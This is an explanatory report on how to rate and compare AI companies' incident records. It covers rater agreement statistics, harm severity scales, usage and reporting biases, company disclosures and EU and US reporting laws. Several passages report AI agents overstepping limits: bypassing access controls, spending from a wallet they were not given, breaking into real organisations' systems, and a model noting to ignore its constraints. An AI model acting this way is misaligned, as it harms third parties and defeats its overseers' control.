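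The sums run over every possible pair of levels, i from one rater and j from the other. O is the number of incidents that received that pair of ratings. E is the number expected to receive it by chance, given how often each rater used each level. The weight w is (i − j)² / (k − 1)², where k is the number of levels. As before, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

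Suppose two raters score five incidents on a five-level scale:

| Incident | Rater A | Rater B | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, an average of 2.8. Pairing each of A's ratings with each of B's gives 25 pairs, with an average squared difference of 4. The divisor (k − 1)² cancels from the numerator and denominator, so kappa is 1 − 2.8/4 = 0.30.

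This is almost the same as the pilot experts' agreement on harm severity, where kappa was 0.31. They agreed more on the EU risk level, where kappa was 0.56. On the usual verbal scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate".

Both raters in the example give the company an average severity of 3, even though their ratings of the first incident differ by three levels. Publishing only the average would hide this disagreement.

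Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. The pilot's 100 severity ratings come from scoring ten incidents on ten harm types, and most incidents presumably involve only a few of those types. Suppose two raters score ten items, and each gives one item a 3 and the rest a 1, but they give the 3 to different items. They agree exactly on 80% of the items, but kappa is −0.11, because raters who almost always answer 1 would agree that often by chance. This effect may account for some of the pilot's low severity figure, so anyone publishing kappa should also publish the percentage of exact matches.

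### What "matching the human baseline" means

The MIT AI Risk Initiative now tells users that its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. But if the experts' agreement is only about 0.31, as in the pilot, a tool can match it while disagreeing with the consensus on many incidents.

The comparison also favours the models. The pilot compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus, which the reviewers had built from their own answers. Suppose two reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four by each giving way twice. The human baseline is then 60%, but each reviewer's original answers match the consensus 80% of the time. A model that matches the consensus on six incidents would meet the baseline while making twice as many errors as either reviewer. A fairer test would compare each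 reviewer's original answers with the consensus too.

A sample of ten is also too small to measure a model's accuracy precisely. If a model matches the consensus on eight of the ten incidents, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The MIT AI Risk Repository therefore treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The 100 severity ratings help less than their number suggests, because they come from only ten sets of news reports. Opus 4.6's improvement on the EU risk level is also weak evidence, because the staff developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents they used to test them. They plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker's later performance.

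The biggest gap for a company rating is that ten incidents are too few to show whether a model is lenient towards particular developers. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 are Anthropic models, and Anthropic is one of the companies a rater would grade. There may be no such bias, but a rater who relies on the tracker's scores can't rule it out.

The pilot also used the ten-type scale, so its results don't cover psychological harm, epistemic harm or child sexual exploitation as separate types. Psychological and epistemic harm may be harder to score than most types. When Mylius spot-checked an earlier version of the tool, its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. These differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers.

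The EU risk level depends mainly on what a system is for, so it can't replace a severity score, even though the experts agreed on the risk level more often. A high-risk recruitment tool can do little damage in a particular case, while a chatbot with lighter legal duties can contribute to a death.

### Harms that the scales miss

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado conclude that severity scales "lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm". They reached this conclusion by applying rules that Gomez and colleagues had drawn up to ten incidents. Severity 4 or above was one of the main triggers for an international response.

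Two of the ten incidents scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, although regulators treated them as severe. They were Incident 1253 and Grok's sexualised images, which users were generating at about 6,700 an hour at the peak. The main harms were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, which didn't fit the descriptions of the levels. The scale also made no allowance for moderate harms in several categories that might together be severe.

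MIT's three new categories address part of this, since a rater can now record psychological harm directly, but they don't account for scale. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single Grok image might rate 2 or 3, while the whole pattern would rate 4 or 5. A rater who listed a repeated failure once, as advised earlier, would therefore understate its seriousness if they scored only a typical image. It is better to give one score for the typical case and another for the whole episode, and to state how many people the episode affected. The episode score will tend to be higher for companies with more users, so comparisons between companies have to allow for usage.

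If a chatbot slightly worsens the mental health of a great many people, there may be no event with a date or victim to record. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a standing condition and suggest watching for abnormal increases above a baseline, as banks do with losses from fraud. That would require companies to publish comparable figures regularly, which they don't yet do. OpenAI has published figures on signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has published figures on "disempowerment potential", which it found to be severe in fewer than one in 1,000 of the conversations it studied. Because these figures measure different things, neither company's can be used to score the severity of harm at the other.

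The scales also don't account for who was harmed. A chatbot that goes along with a delusion is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to a healthy user, and the law treats a sexual deepfake of a child differently from one of an adult. Gomez and colleagues want severity scores to reflect the victim's vulnerability. Raising the score automatically might count that vulnerability twice, because a vulnerable person's injury is often already worse. A rater can avoid this by scoring the injury and noting separately that the victim was a child or was ill. The note is relevant when judging the company, especially if it knew that children or ill people used its product.

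### Thin and early reports

Most severity ratings depend on news reports, which often leave out what a rater most needs to know. Paeth and colleagues point out that the number of people harmed may be unavailable or impossible to establish. Mylius found some much larger gaps between the tool's scores and human ones, and traced some of them to sparse or inconsistent reports.

Missing facts can make a score too high or too low. It may be too high if an early report repeats the worst claim in a lawsuit, or describes an intrusion before anyone knows what the intruder saw. It may be too low if the report leaves out most of the harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of their children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Someone who rated only the first accusations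 would probably have recorded a financial harm to a few families.

A weakness of the MIT scale is that its lowest level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. If a newspaper doesn't mention whether victims needed medical treatment, the incident can get a 1 for physical harm, the same score as an incident in which nobody was hurt. This favours companies whose incidents receive little coverage. The tracker includes a rating of information quality, which a rater should check before using any low score.

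Raters can handle uncertainty by labeling facts as known or potential. Paeth and colleagues describe a taxonomy of failure causes on AIID that uses these labels so editors can upgrade or downgrade an entry as evidence arrives. The same labels would work for severity. A hospitalization that a family describes in a lawsuit would stay "potential" until a medical record, a court finding or the company confirmed it.

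Ratings should also have a date and a rule for reopening them. A rater should look again when:

- a court, regulator or official inquiry publishes findings;
- the number of victims changes substantially;
- a victim dies, or an injury turns out to be permanent;
- the company publishes its own account;
- a news outlet corrects or withdraws a report on which the score depends.

Reviewing every high or disputed score before each new edition of the grades is also worthwhile, because otherwise incidents that stay in the news will get updated scores while the others keep their first ones. Old scores should remain visible with their dates, so a company can see whether its record changed because of a new incident or new evidence about an old one.

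### Rating each incident twice

The procedure begins with a written scale. A good model is the *Proposed data protection harms scale* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. It has three levels and describes the low level in terms a rater can check. At that level, the person is annoyed, worried or mildly distressed, and usually the event happened once, the effect was brief and nothing worse followed. The scale's example is a retailer sending a promotional email to someone who had already unsubscribed.

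A company rating needs descriptions as concrete as this for every type of harm. For the two types discussed above, they might look like this:

| Level | Psychological harm | Exposure of personal data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief worry or annoyance | Data was open to outsiders, but checks show that nobody saw it |
| 2 | Distress that passes within days without treatment | An outsider saw contact details or login tokens, with no known misuse |
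| 3 | Distress that needs treatment or disrupts daily life for weeks | An outsider saw medical, financial or similarly sensitive data, with no known misuse |
| 4 | Hospital treatment, self-harm or lasting illness | Someone used the data for fraud, blackmail or stalking |
| 5 | A death, or level 4 harm to many people | A death, or level 4 harm to many people |

On this scale, the Moltbook breach is a 2 for actual harm and at least a 4 for potential harm. The Cybercab incident that frightened a passenger is a 1 or a 2. The case of a ChatGPT user hospitalized because of delusions the chatbot had encouraged is a 4. The 500,000 users in OpenAI's disclosure have no score, because the figure doesn't show what happened to them.

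With the scale fixed, the rating could go as follows:

1. One person writes a short account of the harm in each incident, with the sources and their dates but without the company's name or any comment on its conduct.
2. Two others score each account without seeing each other's answers. They score actual and potential harm separately for each type of harm that the incident involved.
3. Either of them can mark a score "unrated" if a missing fact could move it by two levels or more.
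4. Before any discussion, someone calculates the exact matches and the weighted kappa across all companies' incidents together, since a single company will usually have too few.
5. The two raters discuss their differences, agree on a score where they can and write down the reason for any change.
6. The published record shows the agreed score, the two original scores and the date.

The first step is adapted from Mylius's tool, which rates severity from a structured list of harms because commentary in the original reports had skewed its ratings. Hiding the company's name should also reduce favouritism, though raters will recognise famous cases. But any mistake in the account will mislead both raters, so one of them should check a sample of accounts against the sources after scoring.

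Leaving the company's conduct out of the severity rating keeps severity separate from blame. Gomez and colleagues' rules exclude the Tumbler Ridge shooting because they class AI as a missed chance to detect the attacker, not as a cause. That is a judgement about OpenAI's part in the event, and it doesn't change the harm, which was eight deaths. A rater who disagrees with the judgement can record their view outside the severity rating.

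If the two raters are still more than one level apart after discussion, a third person should score the incident, and the record should show the full range of scores instead of a single agreed score. When raters often disagree about the same type of harm, the scale's wording is usually unclear. They should then rewrite that part of the scale and rescore the affected incidents for every company.

An unrated incident should never be counted as a 1 or a zero in a company's total score. The number of unrated incidents should appear alongside each company's results, because a company with three mild incidents and nine unrated ones has a very uncertain record. The weight given to each severity level is a separate decision that can change a company's final grade.

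As an extra check, a language model could score every incident after the two raters have finished. It would flag incidents where its score differs from theirs by at least two levels, so that a person can look for a missed fact. As with assigning roles, no model should be the only check on incidents that involve its own maker.

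## Comparing companies that differ in usage and publicity

Even after a rater has merged, assigned and scored the incidents, each company's total depends on its usage and publicity as well as its safety. A company with ten times as many users as another will usually have more incidents even if its products are just as safe, and journalists are more likely to write about a company their readers have heard of. Dividing by usage corrects for size if the rater can find good usage figures, but not for publicity. Most companies also have so few incidents that chance alone can change their ranking.

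### What makes up an incident count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. For one company over one period:

expected entries = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per opportunity, and the reporting probability is the share of those events that become database entries. Multiplying the three gives the average number of entries to expect, and the actual count will vary around it by chance.

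The next table applies the formula to three invented chatbot companies.

| Company | Conversations | Harmful events per million conversations | Reporting probability | Expected entries | Entries per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 million | 1 | 4% | 20 | 4 |
| B | 100 million | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100 million | 4 | 1% | 4 | 4 |

A and B are equally safe, yet A has 20 times as many entries. C causes harm four times as often per use as A but has only a fifth as many entries. After dividing by usage, A still looks four times as harmful as B, and it looks exactly as harmful as C, because journalists are four times as likely to report an incident involving A as one involving B or C.

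A rate therefore compares companies fairly only if their incidents are about equally likely to be reported. That may be roughly true of two American companies with large chatbots for the general public, but it is much less likely for OpenAI and a Chinese developer that sells mainly to businesses.

### Finding a measure of exposure

The measure of exposure should match the harm. Safety researchers compare self-driving cars by crashes per mile, and AI agents might similarly be compared by incidents per task attempted. User numbers are the easiest figures to find for chatbots, but they are a fairly crude measure because one company's users may talk to its chatbot for an hour a day and another's for five minutes a week.

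Companies publish very little of this. Mengesha and colleagues rank the possible methods in four tiers:

1. Take the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as a company's transparency report.
2. Combine several partial sources, such as a survey and a census.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Give no estimate, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

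Deliberate misuse is especially hard to measure because attackers hide what they do and nobody reports most failed attacks, so the number of attempts is unknown. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either. Dividing a company's fraud cases by its total users wouldn't solve the problem, because almost none of those users are fraudsters. It seems better to list misuse incidents without calculating a rate, unless the company publishes how many attempts it detected and blocked.

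### A worked estimate for conversations about suicide

The most detailed published attempt at this kind of adjustment is in the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues, who built their estimate from partial sources:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, about 18% of them in the United States, and OpenAI received roughly 75% of web traffic to the main AI platforms. That gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million American users across all chatbots. The same method gives about 243 million for December 2025.
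2. **Relevant conversations.** In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to 34 million people, this is about 50,000 a week. The totals come to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harmful conversations.** OpenAI had also published test results for successive models. From these, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The totals come to about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

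| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

(The paper gives the last multiple as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which is the right answer with the fraction upside down.)

Harmful conversations increased by two-thirds while the rate of harm per conversation almost halved. The estimate suggests that conversations became safer but that there were far more of them, so the number of harmful conversations alone would make chatbots look more dangerous. Both figures matter, but the rate is a better measure of how careful the developers were.

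The researchers assumed the 60% for 2024 rather than measuring it, and the 33% for 2025 is an average of their three assumed percentages, weighted by usage. The whole improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's tests of its own newer models.

The estimate also depends on several other assumptions:

- The 0.15% figure from October 2025 also holds for every earlier month back to January 2024.
- Each platform's share of web traffic equals its share of users.
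- A person who talks about suicide in a given week has one such conversation.
- ChatGPT does as well in ordinary conversations as it did in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI described the test conversations as "challenging", so the estimated harm rates may be too high.
- Users of other chatbots talk about suicide as often as ChatGPT's users do, and those chatbots respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT.

The last assumption, that every company has the same rates, prevents any ranking because each company's estimated harm then depends only on its size. OpenAI, which had about 60% of traffic at the end of 2025, would account for about 60% of the estimated harmful conversations. The true rates probably differ. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers, and platforms of its kind design their characters to agree with users rather than challenge them. A ranking would need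 each company's own figures, and Google had published none for Gemini.

The researchers describe their confidence as medium. They ran a simulation in which the harm totals could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the conversation totals by a factor of 1.5. Usage rose and the harm rate fell in 58.6% of the runs, both rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% were inconclusive. The simulation varies the two totals independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would change both totals but not the rate, so the simulation may overstate the doubt about the trend. The simulation also doesn't test whether OpenAI's figures apply to other companies.

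The estimate also gives a rough reporting probability. AIID held six individual cases for 2025, or about 1.5 for every million of the estimated 4 million harmful conversations. AIM had 77 matches but only three distinct cases, which is fewer than one per million. Most harmful conversations presumably had no consequence that a newspaper could report. But if one company's chance of an entry is one in a million and another's is three in a million, their counts will differ threefold at the same harm rate and usage, and nobody could tell from the database that the difference came from reporting.

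### When the numbers are small

Suppose two developers' incidents are equally likely to be reported, and a rater knows exactly how many users each developer had. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 12 | 5 |
| Users | 600 million | 100 million |
| Incidents per 100 million users | 2 | 5 |
| 95% interval for the count | 6.2 to 21.0 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
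| 95% interval for the rate per 100 million users | 1.0 to 3.5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |

The small developer has fewer incidents but a rate two and a half times as high. The intervals show how much chance could have affected these figures, based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur in a fixed period. The small developer's interval runs from 1.6 to 11.7 because a company that averages 1.6 incidents a year would have five or more in only 2.5% of years, and one that averages 11.7 would have five or fewer in only 2.5% of years.

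A spreadsheet can calculate both ends of the interval for any count n. The lower end is half the 2.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and the upper end is half the 97.5th percentile of the distribution with 2n + 2 degrees of freedom. Dividing both ends by the number of users gives the interval for the rate.

The two rate intervals overlap between 1.6 and 3.5, so both developers could have a true rate of 2.5, for example. Overlap doesn't prove that the rates are equal, and comparing them directly is more informative. The small developer has a seventh of the users, so if the rates were equal, each of the 17 incidents would have a one in seven chance of involving it, and it would have five or more incidents about 8% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the small developer's rate to the large developer's runs from about 0.7 to 7.6.

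A rater could reasonably write that the small developer's record looks worse but that the difference may be due to chance. They shouldn't rank the two on this evidence, but they could use it to rule out some claims, such as that the small developer's rate is only half the large one's.

More data would narrow the intervals. If both rates stayed the same for four years, the totals would be 48 and 20 incidents, and the intervals would be about 1.5 to 2.7 and 3.1 to 7.7 incidents per 100 million users a year, which no longer overlap. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so a four-year average would mostly describe products that nobody uses any more.

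A company with no recorded incidents can be the hardest to judge, because an empty record is weak evidence of safety when few people use the product. The interval for a count of zero extends up to 3.7 incidents. For a developer with 20 million users, the rate could therefore be as high as 18 per 100 million users, which is worse than either company in the table.

These intervals account only for chance, and they are valid only if the incidents are independent and the counts are correct. If one faulty update causes several incidents, the true uncertainty is greater. If the rater had counted two of the small developer's five incidents as one, the developer's rate would have fallen by a fifth.

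### Which incidents reach a database

The reporting probability is harder to estimate than usage because it depends on events that nobody recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, which has to fit the database's definition.

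The chances at each step multiply, so modest differences at each step become a large difference in the overall chance. An incident with an 80% chance of getting through each of the six steps has a 26% chance of becoming an entry. If the chance at each step is 50%, the overall chance is 1.6%, about a seventeenth as high.

Sudden, shocking events that clearly involve AI are the most likely to be recorded in an incident database, especially if the victims speak English and have the money and confidence to complain. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the problem.

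Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AIID's coverage is skewed towards English-language media and prominent incidents, although Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) still uses AIID as its main source of incident data because its records are stable. AIM, which searches the press in many languages, recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, while AIID recorded 362 in the whole of 2025. This gap doesn't measure the language bias, because AIM also splits events into several incidents and includes general articles.

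The bias probably favours companies outside the English-speaking world, such as Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. A rater could test this by searching a few months of the French or Chinese press for each company. If the rater finds four serious incidents and the databases hold only one of them, the company's count is not comparable with OpenAI's.

Some of xAI's poor record may come from operating in public. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok, which is part of the social network X, produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. Stanford HAI describes screenshots spreading across X within hours. If another company's chatbot had written the same things in a private conversation, the public would have found out only if the user shared them. This only partly excuses xAI, because hate speech does more harm when many people see it, and critics blamed xAI's decision to relax Grok's filters.

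Attention from researchers matters too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents and similar systems, with notes on how each event became public and whether anyone was harmed.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
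| A failure without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness reported to the vendor or published by it | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The main analysis by Kumar and colleagues covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24% of these involved actual harm. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them involving actual harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the share reflects how people disclosed the events, not how risky the agents are. They also decline to calculate failure rates because they have no usage figures.

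A single security researcher testing a company's products could lead to dozens of entries in the company's record in which nobody was hurt. This is another reason to list demonstrations separately. Those entries may even be a good sign, since a company that welcomes such reports can fix the weaknesses.

**Type of harm.** *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) looked for harm to workers in both databases. AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents then in the database and searched their reports for words such as "hiring" and "workplace". The search found 126 incidents, but only 57 were about AI's effects on labour. Of the 33 incidents that matched "compensation", 11 were relevant.

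AIM had a filter, which returned 600 American incidents involving workers between January 2023 and August 2024. AIM classed 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of the whole database. In arts and entertainment, the figure was 70%. Much of this coverage was evidently about what AI might do to workers, and Ledford warns that relying on news reports risks over-representing some sectors.

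A company whose warehouse scheduling software makes many people's working lives worse could therefore still have far fewer recorded incidents than a chatbot company. Comparing companies that sell similar products reduces this problem.

Press interest also changes over time. The OECD sorted its 14 themes into those with a growing, intermittent or shrinking share of media coverage. If most of a company's incidents fall under a theme with a shrinking share, its record may improve even though its conduct hasn't.

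Raters can't measure these biases well enough to correct for them, but they can calculate how large a bias would have to be to change a result. In the invented example, the small developer's incident rate was 2.5 times the large one's. If the press were 2.5 times as likely to report the small developer's incidents, the two would be equally safe. A difference that large seems unlikely if both sell chatbots to the American public, but quite possible if one runs its chatbot on a social network.

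Another option is to compare only deaths and other very serious harm, which police, courts and hospitals usually record whichever company is involved. The companies' reporting probabilities are then probably more similar, but the counts are even smaller, so the intervals are wider.

### When a company publishes its own incidents

A company's decision to publish its incidents can affect their chance of being reported more than anything journalists do. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI systems misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

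OpenAI marked two of the four newest cases as critical. In one of the critical cases, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another of the four, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it on 26 June. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

Publishing these cases raised the probability that OpenAI's incidents are reported, but it didn't change how its agents had behaved. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation traffic. It will therefore probably catch more misbehaviour next year, and its incident count may well keep rising, even if its agents misbehave less.

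A rater also shouldn't automatically add 19 incidents to OpenAI's record. In one of the first six cases that OpenAI published under its new reporting framework, a model in training wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that this happened 27 times. The behavior is worrying, but it harmed nobody outside the company, and AIID normally excludes failures that occur only in testing. The hospital data and wallet cases are different because the models acted on systems or money belonging to others. OpenAI did not name the government website, so a rater would need to check that this case is not the Medicare intrusion, which also happened in June.

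Anthropic's disclosures include a measure of exposure, which incident records almost never have. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own security tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

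Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 6. A rater would need the same figure from OpenAI to compare the two companies. The count was also incomplete or soon out of date, because Anthropic revealed a fourth case of unauthorised access in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

There is a case for giving companies credit when they disclose incidents. Without Anthropic's review, the public might never have learned of its incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. One of the incidents exposed several hundred rows of a real company's data, and the victims could now repair the weaknesses that Claude had used. Disclosure can also lead other companies to disclose. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had published, and it urged other laboratories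 to do similar reviews. If raters lower a company's score for each disclosure, the company that didn't look for incidents gets the best score.

Companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI's framework, published on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, is voluntary, and Forlini notes that the company remains free to conceal cases. Earlier, outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had been almost dormant for a decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The framework is an improvement, but OpenAI published it less than two weeks after outsiders exposed the episode.

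Companies also choose how to describe what they disclose. Anthropic calls its review "proactive", although it began only after OpenAI's announcement and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic lists several ways in which its incidents differ from OpenAI's, most of them flattering to itself. For example, it considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access. This is plausible for two of the three incidents, which involved one run each. But in the four runs of the third incident, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and that METR would have access to all the transcripts. Such a review would be much better evidence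 than the company's own description.

Credit could also encourage padding. A company might publish 30 trivial cases to look open while holding back the two that matter.

Both arguments are right about part of the problem. It makes sense to credit a company for disclosing an incident that outsiders would probably have missed, but not to assume that its list is complete. For each incident, a rater can record:

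- when it happened, when the company found it, when the company told those affected, and when it told the public;
- whether the company published before or after outsiders did;
- how many runs, conversations or users the company searched to find it;
- whether anyone independent has seen the underlying logs.

The dates show how long a company took to find an incident and how long it then took to disclose it. The months before OpenAI found the wallet payment are evidence about its monitoring, while any delay after that was the company's choice. Anthropic acted quickly after identifying its three incidents on 24 July, contacting the organisations on 27 July and publishing on 30 July.

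Incidents that outsiders uncover offer a rough test of whether a company is selective about what it discloses. Suppose outsiders uncover ten incidents at a company in a year, four of which it had already published. The company seems to publish about 40% of its incidents, so if it published 20 that year, that would suggest about 50 in all. The true total is probably higher, because outsiders and the company both tend to find the most conspicuous incidents. If the company knew about the other six and kept quiet, it should get little credit for openness.

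To compare companies, a rater should calculate each company's rate with and without incidents that are public only because the company disclosed them. Suppose the large developer in the earlier example disclosed eight of its 12 incidents itself and the small developer disclosed none. Without those eight, the large developer's rate falls from 2 to about 0.7 per 100 million users, so the small developer's rate is 7.5 times as high instead of 2.5 times. The ratio of 7.5 may be too high, since some of the eight incidents might have become public anyway. But nobody knows what the small developer would have found if it had looked, so the ratio of 2.5 could be far too low.

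## What legally required incident reports add

Voluntary disclosure lets each company decide which of its incidents the public hears about. A law requiring every developer to report would remove that choice and make raters less dependent on what journalists happen to find. Several such laws now exist for AI, but none requires the authorities to publish the reports under the companies' names, so outside raters can't use them. Some older reporting systems, especially the one for automated vehicle crashes, come much closer to what a rater needs.

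### What the AI laws require

The table shows the main duties in Europe and the United States as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Duty applies from | First public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest | None required |
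| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027 | By January 2029 |

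Only Article 55 and the California law bind developers so far, and no summary is due before January 2027.

China imposes a different kind of reporting duty, which matters for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. According to the Future of Life Institute, rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content and to report both that content and misuse by users to the authorities. These reports are mainly about controlling information, so outsiders would learn little about a company's safety even if they could read them.

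### Europe's unclear threshold

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which usually means those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission has told companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

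The article gives no deadline in days, but the EU's Code of Practice does. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show how they will comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the root cause and their response. The Commission issued a form with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A completed form would provide most of the information about control and severity that is missing from news reports. But Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so only the Act's vaguer wording binds it.

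The Code also asks signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models. This is sensible, since a developer may not know what happened inside a customer's product. But an AIID entry could then prompt a company to file a report, and some official reports will start from the same news stories as the databases. If the reports ever became public, a rater couldn't treat a match between a report and a database entry as independent confirmation.

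The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as serious. OpenAI reported its agent's attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (September 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company filed no formal report on another case. In that case, independent security researchers found that OpenAI's agents had in May targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the allegation.

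Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be. By mid-October, the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

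If two companies interpret the reporting threshold differently, the more cautious one will file more reports for the same conduct. The public knows about the missing RubyGems report only because outside researchers found the incident and a journalist asked the Commission about it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine the EU's incident reports or share them with the public.

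Article 73 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the article's starting date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 is not in those sections, but it will cover few systems until the classification takes effect.

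The amendment could eventually help regulators compare companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone will supervise systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive the serious incident reports for them. One authority would then hold the reports for, say, any high-risk product that Google builds on Gemini, instead of 27 countries each holding a few, though outsiders still wouldn't see them.

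### What the American states ask for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), and this results in death or injury;
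- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

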